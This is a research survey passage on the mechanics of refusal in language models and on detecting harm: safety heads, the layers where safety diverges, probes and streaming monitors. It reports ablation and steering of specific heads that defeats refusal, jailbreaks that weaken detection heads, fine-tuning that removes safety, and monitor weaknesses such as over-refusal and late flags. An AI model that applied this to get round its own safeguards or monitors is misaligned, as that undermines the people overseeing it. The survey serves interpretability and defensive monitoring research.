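Some of the earliest head-level evidence came from an exploratory patching experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat in 2023. The researchers used 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", and measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". They copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones and traced much of the effect to six heads in the early and middle layers. Patching these six heads was enough to produce hesitant responses to harmless requests, and doubling their contribution produced outright refusals. The responses still addressed the actual request, for example by explaining why the model couldn't help someone make a pie.

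In the reverse experiment, the researchers suppressed the six heads on harmful requests, but the model still refused. The heads were therefore sufficient to start a refusal but not necessary for one, which suggests that the model had other ways to produce it. The evidence comes from only one model and one sentence pattern, although four of the six heads reappeared when the researchers changed the prompt template.

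Zhou and colleagues got a different result from the same model. For each harmful request, they disabled the one head with the highest Ships score, and the average attack success rate rose from 4 to 64 per cent. In Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama-2, it rose from 27 to 55 per cent. They also disabled each of Llama-2's 1,024 heads in turn, and most made almost no difference. Disabling the same group of heads for every request raised the success rate by 58 to 72 percentage points, depending on the group's size and the test set. The effect peaked at about three heads. When they disabled more, the model began to write nonsense, which doesn't count as a harmful answer.

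How they disabled the heads may explain much of the disagreement with the 2023 result. One of their methods shrinks a head's output to almost nothing. The other keeps the output but flattens the attention weights, so that the head mixes all the available tokens equally. The large effects above come from flattening. Shrinking the output of fixed groups of heads changed the attack success rate by at most 3 percentage points. When they chose heads separately for each request, shrinking raised the rate by an average of 22 points on one test set and 30 on the other.

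Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they extract information from the request, and that other components can make up for a missing output. That may be right, but a flattened head still writes an average over the whole prompt to the residual stream, which the model would rarely meet in normal use. This unusual input could cause part of the damage, in which case the head's normal output is less essential than one would infer from the 64 per cent. General damage is a less likely explanation, because the model's scores on five standard question-answering and reasoning tests fell only slightly.

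The same paper suggests that these heads don't owe their role mainly to safety training. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention parameters with those of the base model, from before that training, the chat model remained almost as safe. The top heads of Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, which share a base model, also overlapped considerably. These results fit Weng and colleagues' finding that probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts before a model has learned to refuse.

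In 2025, Huang and colleagues extended the ablation evidence to Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 harmful prompts, they masked the heads with the highest projection scores and used Llama Guard to judge the answers. Masking a moderate number of heads substantially raised the share of harmful answers. In Llama-2, some heads ranked among the top 50 for every prompt, so the model seems to use the same heads for quite different requests.

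"A few heads" means a larger number here. Fifty heads are about 5 per cent of Llama-2's total, compared with the one to three heads in Zhou and colleagues' main results. With around 200 heads masked, the models' output became very short or incoherent. With 150 masked, 36 per cent of Qwen's answers resembled "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean", up from 4 per cent with 100 masked. A program that counts refusals by looking for "I'm sorry" would wrongly include these confused answers, making it seem that the model had become safer again.

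### From detection heads to refusal heads

These ablations identify heads that affect refusal without showing how the heads affect one another. Chu and colleagues tested whether detection heads drive refusal heads, in six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They began by setting the output of the top-scoring detection heads to zero, up to 5 per cent of all heads, while leaving the refusal heads alone. The refusal heads' contribution to the refusal direction fell steadily. Removing the same number of random heads, averaged over ten draws, hardly changed it. (Removing the neurons most aligned with refusal had an even larger effect.)

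Ablation leaves open the possibility of a shared earlier cause, which is why the researchers added the patching test described earlier, in both directions. Let $C_{\text{harm}}$ and $C_{\text{neut}}$ be the refusal heads' contribution in the untouched runs. With the detection heads' neutral output in the harmful run, the contribution becomes $C_{\text{harm} \leftarrow \text{neut}}$, and with the harmful output in the neutral run it becomes $C_{\text{neut} \leftarrow \text{harm}}$. The shares of the gap that the swaps close are

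$$F = \frac{C_{\text{harm}} - C_{\text{harm}\leftarrow\text{neut}}}{C_{\text{harm}} - C_{\text{neut}}}, \qquad B = \frac{C_{\text{neut}\leftarrow\text{harm}} - C_{\text{neut}}}{C_{\text{harm}} - C_{\text{neut}}}$$

If the contribution is 1.0 on harmful prompts and 0.4 on neutral ones, the gap is 0.6. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 after the swap gives $F = 33$ per cent, and a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives $B = 50$ per cent. The measured values were:

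| Model | Neutral output into harmful run ($F$, %) | Harmful output into neutral run ($B$, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.3 | 51.5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1 | 39.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 30.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 19.5 | 59.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 0.7 | 18.2 |

In the first five models, the swap moved the refusal heads' activity in both directions, by a substantial share of the gap. A shared cause therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The swap left everything before the detection heads unchanged, so if an earlier component drove both sets of heads and no path connected them, the refusal heads' activity would not have changed.

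$B$ is larger than $F$ in all six models, but the two would be equal if the detection heads' signal were just added to signals from other components. A likely reason is that several components detect harmful requests, so a signal from one is often enough to activate the refusal heads, but silencing one leaves the others active. The 2023 experiment fits this explanation, since its six heads could start a refusal but weren't necessary for one.

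LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct is the exception. Its refusal heads also differed less between harmful and neutral prompts to begin with, and Chu and colleagues suggest that its path from detection to refusal is more diffuse or partly bypasses the heads they identified. A model can still depend heavily on a set of components without the particular connection between them that the patching test looked for. When the researchers removed the top 1 per cent of detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons together, then attacked the models with adversarial suffixes, LLaMA-3's safety rate fell from 75 to 2 per cent, the steepest drop of the six models, whereas LLaMA-2's fell only from 54 to 40 per cent.

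The detection heads seem to respond to more than alarming words or unusual prompts. In three models, Chu and colleagues compared the heads' average contribution to the refusal direction on different kinds of prompt. The contribution was about three to four times as large for harmful prompts as for harmless prompts that sound risky (0.276 against 0.082 in Qwen3, for example). It was smaller for hard mathematics problems than for ordinary neutral prompts, so difficulty doesn't activate the heads. Risky-sounding prompts scored above neutral ones in Guanaco and Qwen3, which suggests some sensitivity to wording. These figures are averages, but a monitor has to classify each prompt individually, so its accuracy also depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap.

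### Heads that stay active when refusal fails

A head-level monitor could not detect a successful jailbreak if the attack suppressed every head that signals harm. In Llama-2, Huang and colleagues found that the combined score of the top eight heads was lower on every type of jailbreak prompt they tried than on the original requests. But different attacks weakened different heads, and one attack made a particular head more active.

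Yin and colleagues examined this more closely in a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They wanted pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version, and about 10,000 attack attempts produced only 378 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored each head on harmless, harmful and attacked prompts by its contribution to the direction traced back from the middle layers. To compare two types of prompt, with score distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$, they used the overlap coefficient:

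$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x), p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

The overlap between a head's score distributions for harmful and harmless prompts is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all. Heads with an overlap below 0.5 counted as responsive to harm. The researchers then checked whether an attack changed these heads' scores.

Attacks left most of the responsive heads roughly unchanged. Among the 416 heads examined in Llama-3, 80 responsive heads stayed stable, 21 weakened and 17 strengthened. Among the 480 in Llama-2, the counts were 43, 20 and 19. The weakened heads were mostly in the first few layers and the strengthened ones mostly in the middle layers.

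Yin and colleagues then intervened on requests that the models had always refused. Pushing the output of eight of the weakened heads away from refusal raised the attack success rate to 95.0 per cent in Llama-3 and 81.6 per cent in Llama-2. The same push on about 20 random heads gave 4.0 and 10.2 per cent, so the effect depends on which heads are pushed. As they acknowledge, this shows that suppressing these heads is enough to defeat refusal, but not that real attacks work only this way. Pushing the heads' output is also a stronger intervention than removing them, and it doesn't show that refusal depends on their normal output.

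The evidence about the strengthened heads is weaker. Suppressing them during attacks lowered the average activity of later heads by 18 per cent in Llama-2 and 14 per cent in Llama-3. The attacks had already lowered this activity by about 44 per cent in Llama-2 and 28 per cent in Llama-3, compared with the plain harmful requests. The strengthened heads therefore supply part of the signal that persists, and most of it must come from other components.

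It is also not certain what these heads respond to. When Yin and colleagues split each head's score by token, the words of the original request contributed little, and about equally, to the scores of the weakened and strengthened heads. Nearly all the difference came from the wording the attack added, which lowered the weakened heads' scores and raised the strengthened heads' scores. Yin and colleagues take the strengthened heads as a sign that the model still represents the harm. But a head that responds mainly to the attack's wording may be detecting the attack instead. A control for this would be to put harmless requests into the same templates.

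The stable heads don't raise this problem, and the detector that Yin and colleagues built uses a broader set of components than the strengthened heads. It reads activations from the prompt and requires no training. Averaged over ten collections of harmful and harmless prompts, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) was 0.888 in Llama-3-8B, close to the 0.880 of WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier, but only 0.752 in Llama-2-7B. So a harm signal often remains after a successful attack, at least in open-weight models of this size, but its usefulness depends on the model.

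Raw attention patterns look less promising for monitoring. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that harmful wrappers, text placed around a request to make the model comply, consistently drew attention, and by nearly the same amount whether the model complied or refused. A shift in attention can therefore show that a head is responding to something in the prompt without indicating whether the attack will work.

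### Different scores choose different heads

Different scores can identify different heads. Zhou and colleagues tested this most directly, because they changed only the ablation method and kept the model fixed. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the ten heads that scored highest under flattening overlapped very little with the ten that scored highest when the researchers shrank the heads' outputs. The flattening list stayed fairly consistent across sets of harmful requests, while the shrinking list varied more.

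The location of the important heads also depends on the method. Huang and colleagues' projection score favours heads in the middle and upper layers of Llama-2, but Yin and colleagues could make the same model comply by intervening mainly on heads in its first few layers. These results can both be right, because a direct projection favours heads that write the refusal signal, while tracing the direction backwards identifies heads that supply those heads' input. Neither list is therefore a definitive set of safety heads.

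Chu and colleagues found largely the same refusal heads when they changed only the data. They repeated the selection five times, each time with a random 80 per cent of their prompt pairs, and compared the lists by Jaccard overlap (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one). The average overlap was between 0.79 and 0.97, depending on the model. In a model with 1,024 heads, two random selections of 3 per cent of the heads would overlap by only about 0.015. However, any two of the samples share most of their prompts, and every run uses the same formula, so the test doesn't show that another method would select the same heads. Chu and colleagues also report the test only for refusal heads and neurons, not for detection heads.

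A high overlap can even result from the way a program breaks ties rather than from a shared mechanism, as Sheng and Fu (2026) showed in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They studied a small model trained to write steps of formal proofs, and compared the ten top-scoring heads in an ordinary version of the model and a version with three-quarters of its weights forced to zero. The lists overlapped by 0.666, but many heads had exactly the same score, and the program broke ties in both versions by taking the heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. A scoring method that produced no ties gave an overlap of 0.006, about what would be expected by chance.

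That study did not cover safety heads, and scores such as Ships or a dot product will rarely tie exactly. But they can be so close that small changes decide which heads are selected. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state their scoring and tie-breaking rules and report how well a random selection would have done. For safety heads, it would also help to run several scores on the same model and publish the overlap, as Zhou and colleagues did for their two kinds of ablation.

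### Whether the heads form a circuit

Chu and colleagues call the detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads together a circuit, which implies that causal connections between these components produce refusals. They have good evidence for one such connection in five of their six models, where patching the detection heads changes the refusal heads. Earlier work had shown less, because ranking heads by ablation or projection does not reveal any connections between them.

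This evidence still falls short of the full claim. Even in those five models, replacing the detection heads' output on harmful prompts left about 65 to 80 per cent of the gap in place, so other routes must carry or duplicate much of the signal. The patching test measured activity along the refusal direction, not whether the model refused. Chu and colleagues remove, swap or strengthen the chosen components. Sheng and Fu describe the opposite test, circuit extraction, which keeps the chosen components, ablates the others and checks that the behaviour survives. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, searched a small model by ablation and found no compact set of heads or layers responsible for refusal.

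The patching results in LLaMA-2, Mistral, Guanaco, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 support what is more accurately called a "pathway", but there is little evidence of even a pathway in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

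## The layers where harmfulness can be read

A monitor has to read activations at some layer, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts may begin to differ at one layer, a probe may distinguish them best at another, and the components that determine the model's response may be elsewhere. Knowing one of these depths therefore doesn't help much in finding the other two.

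### Where harmful and harmless prompts diverge

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a major source of the idea that particular layers handle safety. The researchers put every request into a template that ends with the same words, so the last token starts with the same vector for every request. Any later difference in that vector must have come through attention heads.

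They ran 100 ordinary and 100 malicious requests through four chat models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and recorded the last token's vector $v^k$ after each layer $k$. Then they drew random pairs, 500 times over, and compared the angle between an ordinary request $n$ and a malicious one $m$ with the angle between two ordinary requests, $n$ and $n'$:

$$g_k = \text{avg}\left[\angle\left(v^k_{n}, v^k_{m}\right) - \angle\left(v^k_{n}, v^k_{n'}\right)\right]$$

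The subtraction accounts for the angle that opens between any two requests on different subjects. If pairs of ordinary requests are 30 degrees apart at some layer and mixed pairs are 45 degrees apart, the gap is 15 degrees.

In all four models the gap was close to zero in the first few layers, widened quickly somewhere in the middle and then levelled off. Three of the models had published base versions, from before safety training, which showed no noticeable gap at any layer. Li and colleagues concluded that safety training creates the safety layers.

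This result can be reconciled with that of Weng and colleagues, whose probes separated harmful from harmless prompts in base models. The angle depends on every entry of the vector, so a small but consistent difference hardly changes it, whereas a probe can put all its weight on that difference. The gap therefore appears where the difference between the two kinds of request becomes large, which may be well after the first layer that contains any information about harm.

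The curve gives only a rough range, so Li and colleagues also multiplied the weights of a block of consecutive layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless prompts with alarming verbs the model then refused. Llama-2-7b-chat normally refused 169. Strengthening layers 9 to 14 by 15 per cent raised this to 237, and starting the block at layer 6 raised it to 297. Starting at layer 5 lowered it to 189, so they chose layers 6 to 14. In Phi-3-mini they weakened the layers instead, and weakening layers 11 to 15 reduced refusals the most, from 270 to 149.

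This step counts refusals, so it finds the layers that most influence refusing, which may not be the layers that detect harm. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) used a similar test on one layer at a time and picked layer 13 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and layer 18 in Qwen2.5. It tested only the eleventh layer onwards, on the assumption that earlier layers have no safety role, so it could not have picked most of the range found in Llama-2.

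The best evidence that the located layers matter comes from fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues trained the four models further on data designed to weaken refusal, the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose by an average of 58 percentage points. It rose by only 3 points when they froze the safety layers, and freezing other blocks of layers gave no such protection. Freezing the safety layers was less effective when the data included openly harmful examples. With one of these for every five ordinary examples, Llama-2 failed to refuse 68.3 per cent of harmful requests with the layers frozen and 93.5 per cent without freezing.

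Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating this work. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, found the same divergence with nine other sets of harmful prompts, but could not reproduce the exact layer ranges in any of the four models. They also tested methods that pick out individual weights or neurons. They ran each method on ten datasets and measured overlap by dividing the number of components selected every time by the number selected at least once. Most results fell between 0.28 and 0.72. This measure is strict, so even a reliable method can score well below 1. If every dataset independently recovered 95 per cent of one true set and nothing else, the overlap would be about 0.6. But the overlap fell much further when they excluded components that also matter for ordinary requests, from 0.62 to 0.16 for the neuron method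 in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The divergence itself has held up better. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found it in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The gap was again almost absent in the earliest layers and rose steeply in the middle ones. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the comparison to models that reason before answering, at the start of the reasoning and at the final answer.

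Zhang and colleagues also found a reason to be cautious about treating the divergence as a sign of harmfulness. They trained small classifiers on the last token's activations, using 100 malicious prompts and 100 ordinary ones, and the classifiers easily separated the two groups. But when given 100 harmless prompts of the kind that cause over-refusal, the classifiers labeled most of them malicious. Using 1,000 prompts of each kind gave the same result.

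The choice of training prompts probably contributed to this. The researchers had removed ordinary prompts that the models refused, so a classifier could score well just by detecting the tendency to refuse. The classifiers also used the last token, where Zhao and colleagues had found the refusal signal. A layer where malicious and ordinary prompts are far apart may therefore be a poor place to tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous.

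### Where a probe reads harm best

Most safety classifiers that are themselves language models, such as Llama Guard, give their verdict by generating a word, so they rely on the last layer. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier layers would do better. They trained a separate linear probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B and averaged each probe's F1 scores over seven safety benchmarks. The highest scores, about 79 per cent, came from probes on the middle layers. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold the most abstract representation of what a text means, while the last ones turn it into predictions about the next word.

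Jiao and colleagues' detector, SIREN, combines all the layers instead of picking one. For each layer, it averages the activations over the text's tokens and trains a linear probe on the average, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights towards zero. It then rescales the sizes of the weights to add up to one and keeps the largest until their sum passes a threshold. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and a threshold of 0.75, it would keep the first two. Jiao and colleagues call the activation entries selected this way "safety neurons", although they can come from the residual stream as well as from the MLPs.

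Each layer $l$ also gets a weight based on its probe's F1 score $f_l$ on validation data:

$$\alpha_l = \frac{f_l - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

If the best layer scores 0.79 and the worst 0.69, a layer at 0.75 gets a weight of 0.6 and the worst layer gets zero. SIREN multiplies the selected entries by these weights, joins them into one long vector and passes it to a small neural network that classifies the text as harmful or not. SIREN does not change the language model.

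Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, building it each time on the general-purpose model from which the developer had made the guard:

| Underlying model | SIREN, average F1 (%) | Guard model, average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

The averages favour SIREN partly because it was trained on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks, while the guard models follow their own developers' definitions of harm, which the benchmarks may not share. Even so, Qwen3Guard scored higher than SIREN on two of the seven, ToxicChat and WildGuard, at both sizes. SIREN also beat the guard models in a fairer test, on a benchmark of reasoning traces it had not been trained on. Its average lead over the guard models with 8 billion parameters was 11.2 points.

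It is less clear how much of SIREN's performance comes from combining layers. On Qwen3-4B, it scores about 8 points higher than the best single-layer probe, but some of that gain may come from SIREN's nonlinear final classifier, since the single-layer probes are linear. Weighting the layers by performance instead of equally added 1.3 points in each of the two smallest models.

The probe selected few entries. In Llama-3.2-1B, 571 of 32,706 (1.75 per cent) were enough for an average F1 of 84.0, and 4,214 gave 85.8. The selection shows how few entries a detector needs, but the others may also contain information about harm, because the penalty tends to leave only one of several entries that carry the same information.

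Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, did the opposite and read only the final layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, at the last token. Their classifier is a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, which they trained and tested separately on three datasets:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, direct requests only | 0.997 | 0.985 | 99.1 |
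| BeaverTails | 0.841 | 0.814 | 82.7 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 83.5 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The classifier missed nearly one in five harmful texts on BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0.

Each row uses the same model, layer and kind of classifier, so the spread of more than 16 points must come from the data. Khatri and colleagues left the adversarial prompts out of WildJailbreak, so their test contained no jailbreaks. They kept about 100,000 plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, which may differ in wording or subject as well as in harmfulness. BeaverTails pairs questions with answers and labels each pair by whether the answer is harmful, which is harder to judge because a dangerous question can get a safe answer. AEGIS 2.0 draws on conversations between people and language models and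 covers 12 kinds of hazard. The 99 per cent score on WildJailbreak therefore shows that direct requests are easy to sort, but not how well the same classifier would sort disguised ones.

The two lower scores are more useful, because SIREN has scores on the same datasets with the same underlying model. It reached 83.8 per cent on BeaverTails and 82.9 on AEGIS 2.0, almost level with the final-layer classifier. The papers may have used different test splits or ways of averaging, so a difference of a point means little. But if the last layer had lost much of the information about harm, its classifier should have done clearly worse. A more likely explanation is that the information survives to the end in a form that a linear probe reads less well and a larger network can still recover. (Khatri and colleagues describe it as linearly separable, but a six-layer network can't show that.)

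The middle layers are therefore a sensible default for a simple linear probe, and a developer with enough labelled data could probably use the final layer as well. Neither result shows how well a probe works on data unlike its training set.

### Where the response is decided

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked for the influential layers with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. In practice this is activation patching with a particular score. They took pairs of prompts such as "Write a tutorial on how to make an bomb" and the same sentence with "a book", and copied a component's activations from the neutral run into the harmful one. Let $P_{\text{harm}}$ and $P_{\text{neut}}$ be the probabilities for the next token in the two untouched runs, and $P^{*}_{\text{harm}}(M)$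 the probabilities in the harmful run after the swap at component $M$. The indirect effect is

$$\text{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{neut}} \rVert_1 - \lVert P^{*}_{\text{harm}}(M) - P_{\text{neut}} \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences over the vocabulary. Suppose the next token can only be "Sorry" or "Sure", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the harmful prompt and 0.1 and 0.9 on the neutral one. The distance is 1.6. If the swap makes the two words equally likely, the distance falls to 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.8. A negative value means that the swap moved the output further from the neutral run.

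In six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the middle layers scored close to zero, the late layers above zero and the final layer below zero. Within the late layers, the effect came mainly from the MLPs. Their scores reached about 0.15 in the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and 0.25 in the 3-billion-parameter one, but only 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.01 in its base version. Most attention blocks scored close to zero. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation arises in late layers and results mainly from failures in MLPs.

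The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. It measures the first token after the prompt, and a chat model usually refuses requests this explicit. A component that moves the output towards the neutral run may therefore normally help to produce the refusal. Or it may only carry the difference between bombs and books, which affects the next word whether or not safety is involved. In the paper's worked example, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most probable next token was "calor" before the swap and "shelter" after the swap with the largest effect. Neither looks like the start of a refusal or of bomb-making instructions.

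The pattern over depth also has a simpler explanation, which is that the swap probably covered only what each layer adds to the residual stream. The paper describes replacing all of a layer's hidden states, but replacing the whole stream after the last layer would reproduce the neutral output exactly and give the highest possible score, and the final layer scored below zero. If only the additions were swapped, other layers can compensate for a change in a middle layer, much as backup heads do for a disabled head, but fewer layers remain to compensate for a change in a late one. The final layer's score could be negative because its addition from one run did not fit the stream from the other, and not because a special mechanism there controls refusal.

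Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) have better evidence about behaviour in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, because they generated whole responses and had Llama Guard 3 judge them. For each of four models, they found the layer $l^*$ where removing the refusal direction produced the most harmful answers. The stream entering that layer is the sum of $2l^* + 1$ terms, which are the token's embedding and the attention and MLP outputs of each earlier layer. They then removed the direction from these terms one by one to find a small set with the same effect.

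Testing every combination was impossible, so they started with all the components and repeatedly dropped the one that mattered least. The first round of dropping used the amount of refusal direction left in the stream, which is quick to measure, and the second used the attack success rate itself. The sets they ended up with were:

| Model | Attention parts, by layer | MLP parts, by layer | Share of earlier components | Effect kept (%) |
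|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4, 6, 9, 10, 11 | 4, 6–12 | 13 of 27 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 6, 12, 14–18 | 11 of 39 | 90.9 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 9, 13 | 4, 6–13 | 11 of 29 | 96.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (24B) | 8, 11 | 9–16 | 10 of 35 | 100.5 |

Siu and colleagues also removed the direction from only the components they had dropped. Gemma then gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of requests and Phi to 3.3 per cent, but Mistral gave them to 17.8 per cent and Qwen to 34.6 per cent, so in Mistral and Qwen the dropped components also carry some of the signal.

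Changing fewer components also did less damage. Removing the direction from every earlier component in Phi-4-Mini lowered its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 28.1 points. Removing it from only the selected components, and from only about half of the entries in each activation, lowered the score by 1.4 points and kept 93.2 per cent of the effect on refusal.

These sets are not very sparse. They contain between a quarter and a half of the available components, and each attention component includes all the heads in its layer. The sets show where the refusal direction comes from, but neither study shows which components produce the dangerous content once a model has started to comply.

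### Attention heads and MLPs

Siu and colleagues' sets contain more MLPs than attention components in every model, but the largest single contributions to the refusal direction came from attention. The MLPs' contributions were smaller and spread over more layers. In Qwen3-4B, the MLPs in layers 12 and 14 contributed against refusal. An attention component in an early layer sometimes contributed more than many later components, so its output seems to pass through the layers in between largely intact.

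This appears to conflict with Ganguli and Moraffah's near-zero scores for attention because the two studies looked at different parts of the network. Siu and colleagues examined only the layers before $l^*$, where heads bring information about the request to the last token. Ganguli and Moraffah found their effects in the late layers, where most of that information has already arrived and MLPs can process it. Weng and colleagues found that safety training made the MLPs push much harder towards refusal words, which fits this order.

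Other work doesn't clearly favor attention or MLPs. *LLM-VA* (2026) scored both parts of several models for their contribution to safety decisions and found similar distributions, with higher scores in later layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which compares two safety-trained models with their counterparts, attributes refusal to MLPs and to the network's middle blocks.

Research on attention heads therefore covers an important part of the process, probably its beginning, but leaves out much of what turns a recognised danger into a refusal. This matters less for a monitor, because a probe on the residual stream reads the combined output of all the earlier heads and MLPs. But an intervention on heads alone does not alter the MLPs, which may restore the behaviour it was meant to change.

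## Detecting harm while a response is being written

Jiao and colleagues tested their classifiers on complete texts, as did Khatri and colleagues. A streaming monitor has to classify an unfinished response, and its flag is useful only if it comes before the user has read the dangerous part.

### Lead time

The lead time of a flag is the number of tokens between the flag and the point where the harmful content becomes usable:

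$$\text{lead time} = u - f$$

Here $f$ is the token at which the monitor flags the response, and $u$ is the first token at which the text would materially help someone cause harm. Suppose a 300-token answer opens with general chemistry, starts giving dangerous instructions at token 120 and becomes usable at token 160, so $u = 160$. A flag at token 100 has a lead time of 60 tokens, and a flag at token 150 has a lead time of 10. A flag at token 200 has a lead time of −40, so anyone reading the response as it is written has already seen enough to help them cause harm.

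Deciding where $u$ falls takes expert judgement, so researchers usually mark the onset instead, the first harmful token (token 120 in this example). Others report only how far through the response the flag came. This is harder to interpret because a flag after 18 per cent of a response is early if the harm starts halfway through, but late if it starts in the first sentence.

A classifier that reads only the prompt gives the earliest warning, because it runs before the model writes anything. But it has to predict what the model will write, and the same request can lead to a refusal, a safe answer or a dangerous one. A streaming monitor can also end up relying on the prompt to predict harm, because activations during the response still carry information about the prompt.

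In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge complete responses and then ran it on responses as they were being written. It caught 98.4 per cent of the harmful responses but also flagged 36.8 per cent of the harmless ones. By the counts in their dataset, a rule that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt, whatever the answer said, would have caught 98.8 per cent of the harmful responses and flagged 37.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The classifier and the rule might not flag the same responses, but their rates are close enough to suspect that the classifier was mostly judging the prompt. A monitor that judges the response itself must be able to separate harmful from harmless answers to the same kind of request.

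A developer can also gain time by delaying what the user sees. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each finished sentence while the model writes the next one into a hidden buffer, and the software displays only sentences that pass. A flag raised a few tokens after harmful text begins can then still keep the user from seeing it, but all text appears one sentence late.

### Labels for an unfinished response

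Training data for these monitors usually has one label per response, although a harmful response often opens harmlessly. Two answers might begin with the same paragraph about bleach, after which one gives advice on storing it and the other explains how to hurt someone with it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, point out what ordinary training does in this case. If a share $q$ of the responses with this opening are harmful, the average loss for predicting a probability $p$ is

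$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. With one harmful and one harmless answer, the probe learns to give every token of the shared paragraph a probability of 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

A streaming monitor can also raise a false alarm at every token. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless tokens, and these errors were independent, it would stop 26 per cent of harmless 300-token responses. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but the false-alarm rate per token must still be much lower than the rate that is acceptable per response.

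Li, Sheng and colleagues dealt with this by labelling individual tokens. Their dataset, FineHarm, has 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a simple rule then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. The word "kitchen" therefore counts as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence. The researchers had first tried two more sophisticated methods, including asking a strong language model to point out the harmful words, but judged neither usable.

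Their Streaming Content Monitor learns a score $c_i$ for each token and, during training only, a score $c_{\text{hol}}$ for the whole response. A consistency constraint ties them together:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\ln\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,\max_i c_i\right)$$

If the response score is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is $-\ln 0.28$, or about 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, the penalty falls to about 0.05. The constraint does not penalize high token scores when the response score is low. At a response score of 0.05, the penalty stays below about 0.05 whatever the token scores are, so only the token labels discourage false alarms in harmless text. In use, the monitor stops the response after $k$ tokens have crossed the threshold. Raising $k$ increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

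In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) present a monitor from the Chinese company Alibaba that needs only one label per response for training, because they assume that harmful responses start harmless and then turn harmful. They train it to score the first ten tokens as harmless and the last ten to match the label of the whole response. For the tokens in between, they penalise frequent changes in the score and any fall in the estimated harm. These rules suit a response that becomes harmful partway through, but they mislabel the opening of one that is harmful from its first sentence.

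Kelp also keeps a risk state, a vector $s_t$ that it updates at each token. Leaving out one small final step, the update is

$$s_t = (1 - z_t)\odot s_{t-1} + z_t \odot \hat s_t$$

where $\hat s_t$ is a new estimate computed from the current activation and the previous state, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Each entry of $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state to replace. If an entry of the state is 0.2 and the new estimate is 0.8, it moves to 0.26 when $z_t$ is 0.1 and to 0.74 when $z_t$ is 0.9. The final step pushes the state a little further in the direction it has just moved, in order to anticipate rising risk. In use that push is only 1/2048 of the latest change, so it can hardly add any lead time.

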